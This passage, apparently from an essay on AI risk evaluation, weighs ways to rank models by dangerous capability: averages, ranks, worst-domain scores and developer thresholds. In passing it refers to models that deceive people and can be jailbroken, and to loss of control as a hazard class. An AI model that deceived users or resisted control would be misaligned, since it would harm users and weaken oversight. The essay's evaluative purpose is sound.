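A second weakness of weighted averages is that they depend on the size of the gaps between scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that test scores are a fair guide to which of two models is better but a poor guide to how much better. On a harder biology test, A, B and C might score 5, 9 and 5.5 instead of 5, 9 and 7. Their order in biology would be unchanged, but with equal weights A's average would now be higher than C's, at 7.0 to 6.8.

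Using ranks instead of scores avoids that difficulty but creates another. Adding up each model's ranks gives 5 for C, 6 for A and 7 for B, with the lowest total marking the most dangerous model. Suppose two new models score between A and C in cyber and come last in everything else. C's total rises to 7 while A's stays at 6, so A is now ranked most dangerous, although neither A nor C has changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule for combining several rankings that avoids this problem must either override some unanimous preferences or let one ranking dictate the result.

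### Ranking by the worst domain

One alternative is to rank each model by its most dangerous ability. This fits how people often think about catastrophic risk, since great skill at hacking is just as dangerous in a model that is bad at biology. Averaging across domains would let the model's weakness in biology offset its skill at hacking.

By this rule, A and B tie with 9, and C, which ranked as the most dangerous under equal weights, comes last with 8.

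The rule works only if a 9 in cyber means the same as a 9 in biology. If the cyber testers had marked a little more strictly and given A an 8.5, B alone would come first. Real test results are much harder to compare, and there is no obvious way to put a success rate on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, on the same scale as a percentage on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts different benchmarks on one scale, but that scale is based on how difficult the tests are for models. A Cyber-ECI of 170 and a score of 170 on a similar biology index could correspond to very different amounts of harm.

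Ranking by the worst domain also ignores every score except the highest. A model with scores of 9, 9 and 9 would tie with one that scored 9, 1 and 1, even though the first could cause harm in three domains.

A US proposal from 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have government agencies build the missing common scale. The standards institute NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. These levels would be based on the US categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. If a given level meant comparable danger in each domain, ranking models by their worst domain would make sense. But the agencies would first have to agree which cyberattacks are as bad as which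 biological attacks, so the scale would reflect a judgement about harms, as weights do.

### How developers' thresholds avoid a single order

The developer policies that METR compares set separate thresholds for different capabilities rather than ranking models by overall risk. The thresholds are tied to precautions such as better protection of the model's weights or limits on who can use the dangerous capability. OpenAI's framework has separate levels for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's has thresholds for weapons, cyber and AI research, and its latest update added manipulation and misalignment, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's covers biological and chemical weapons and automated research, but not cyber.

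In its simplest form, the rule is that a model with score sᵢ in domain i needs that domain's precautions if

sᵢ ≥ tᵢ

where tᵢ is the threshold. With thresholds of 8 in all three domains, model A would need cyber precautions, B biological ones, and C precautions against autonomous action. Nobody would have to decide which of the three is the most dangerous.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity but not for biology. The Signal (2026) reported in September that OpenAI responded by limiting Astra's most dangerous capabilities to a vetted coalition while it prepared to release the model more widely. If OpenAI had known only that Astra ranked first for overall risk, it would have known that something needed restricting but not which capabilities.

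Thresholds still involve judgements about harm. A developer that sets a low threshold for cyber and a high one for biology has in effect given cyber more weight. The rule can also miss risk that builds up across domains. If the threshold were 8 in every domain, a model that scored 7.9 in all of them would need no precautions, while one that scored 8, 1 and 1 would. Separate thresholds may also overlook combinations of abilities. A model that can both hack and carry out long plans unaided is probably more dangerous than either ability alone would suggest.

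The thresholds also have to be clear enough to apply. The Institute's experts want Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. They also object that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release. A threshold that separates the hazards sensibly still gives limited protection if the company can reinterpret or override it after seeing the test results.

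### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking is still useful, because testing is expensive and testers have to decide which models to examine first. Because of the general factor, a model with a high overall score is likely to score well in most hazard domains. Ranking models by that score takes almost no extra work, since the benchmark results already exist.

The overall score works well for ruling models out. A model 20 points behind the leaders on the ECI is unlikely to be the best at anything dangerous, unless its developer trained it specially for that. The score works badly among the leaders because their overall scores are close. A tester who had time for only one of the imaginary models and chose the one with the highest average would pick C, and would miss both the model that is best at hacking and the one that is best at biology. A better method is to use the overall score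 to draw up a shortlist, then run a cheap test in each domain to decide which models get the expensive tests.

The general factor also measures capability, so it can't stand in for the other terms in the harm formula. Scores on the Risk Index's tests correlate only weakly with general capability. Knowing that a model is the most capable overall therefore doesn't help much in predicting how easily someone could jailbreak it or how often it lies.

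The better argument for a single ranking may be that it is easier to communicate. Ministers, journalists and customers won't read a table of scores for every hazard, and a list with one name at the top gets more attention than a careful comparison. The proposal for a common hazard scale contains a more formal version of this argument, which is that without a shared measure, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts are less certain who is liable.

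But a message can be short without combining every domain into a single ranking. "Critical for cyber" is as brief as "most dangerous" and also names the hazard people should guard against. AISI reports chemistry and biology, cyber, and autonomy separately in a document written for the public. The hazard scale could also give a separate level for each of its three hazards, and regulators could still attach a requirement to every level.

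A single index can also lead developers to make the wrong improvements. If GPT-5.5 had matched Claude Opus 4.7 on the virology questions in May, its Risk Index would have fallen from 42.3 to 35.3, almost level with Claude's, even though it would have resisted other attacks no better and deceived people just as often. OpenAI might well have been right to make that change first. But a developer that only wants a better place on the list will work on the test where its score is easiest to improve, which may not be the test that measures the worst hazard.
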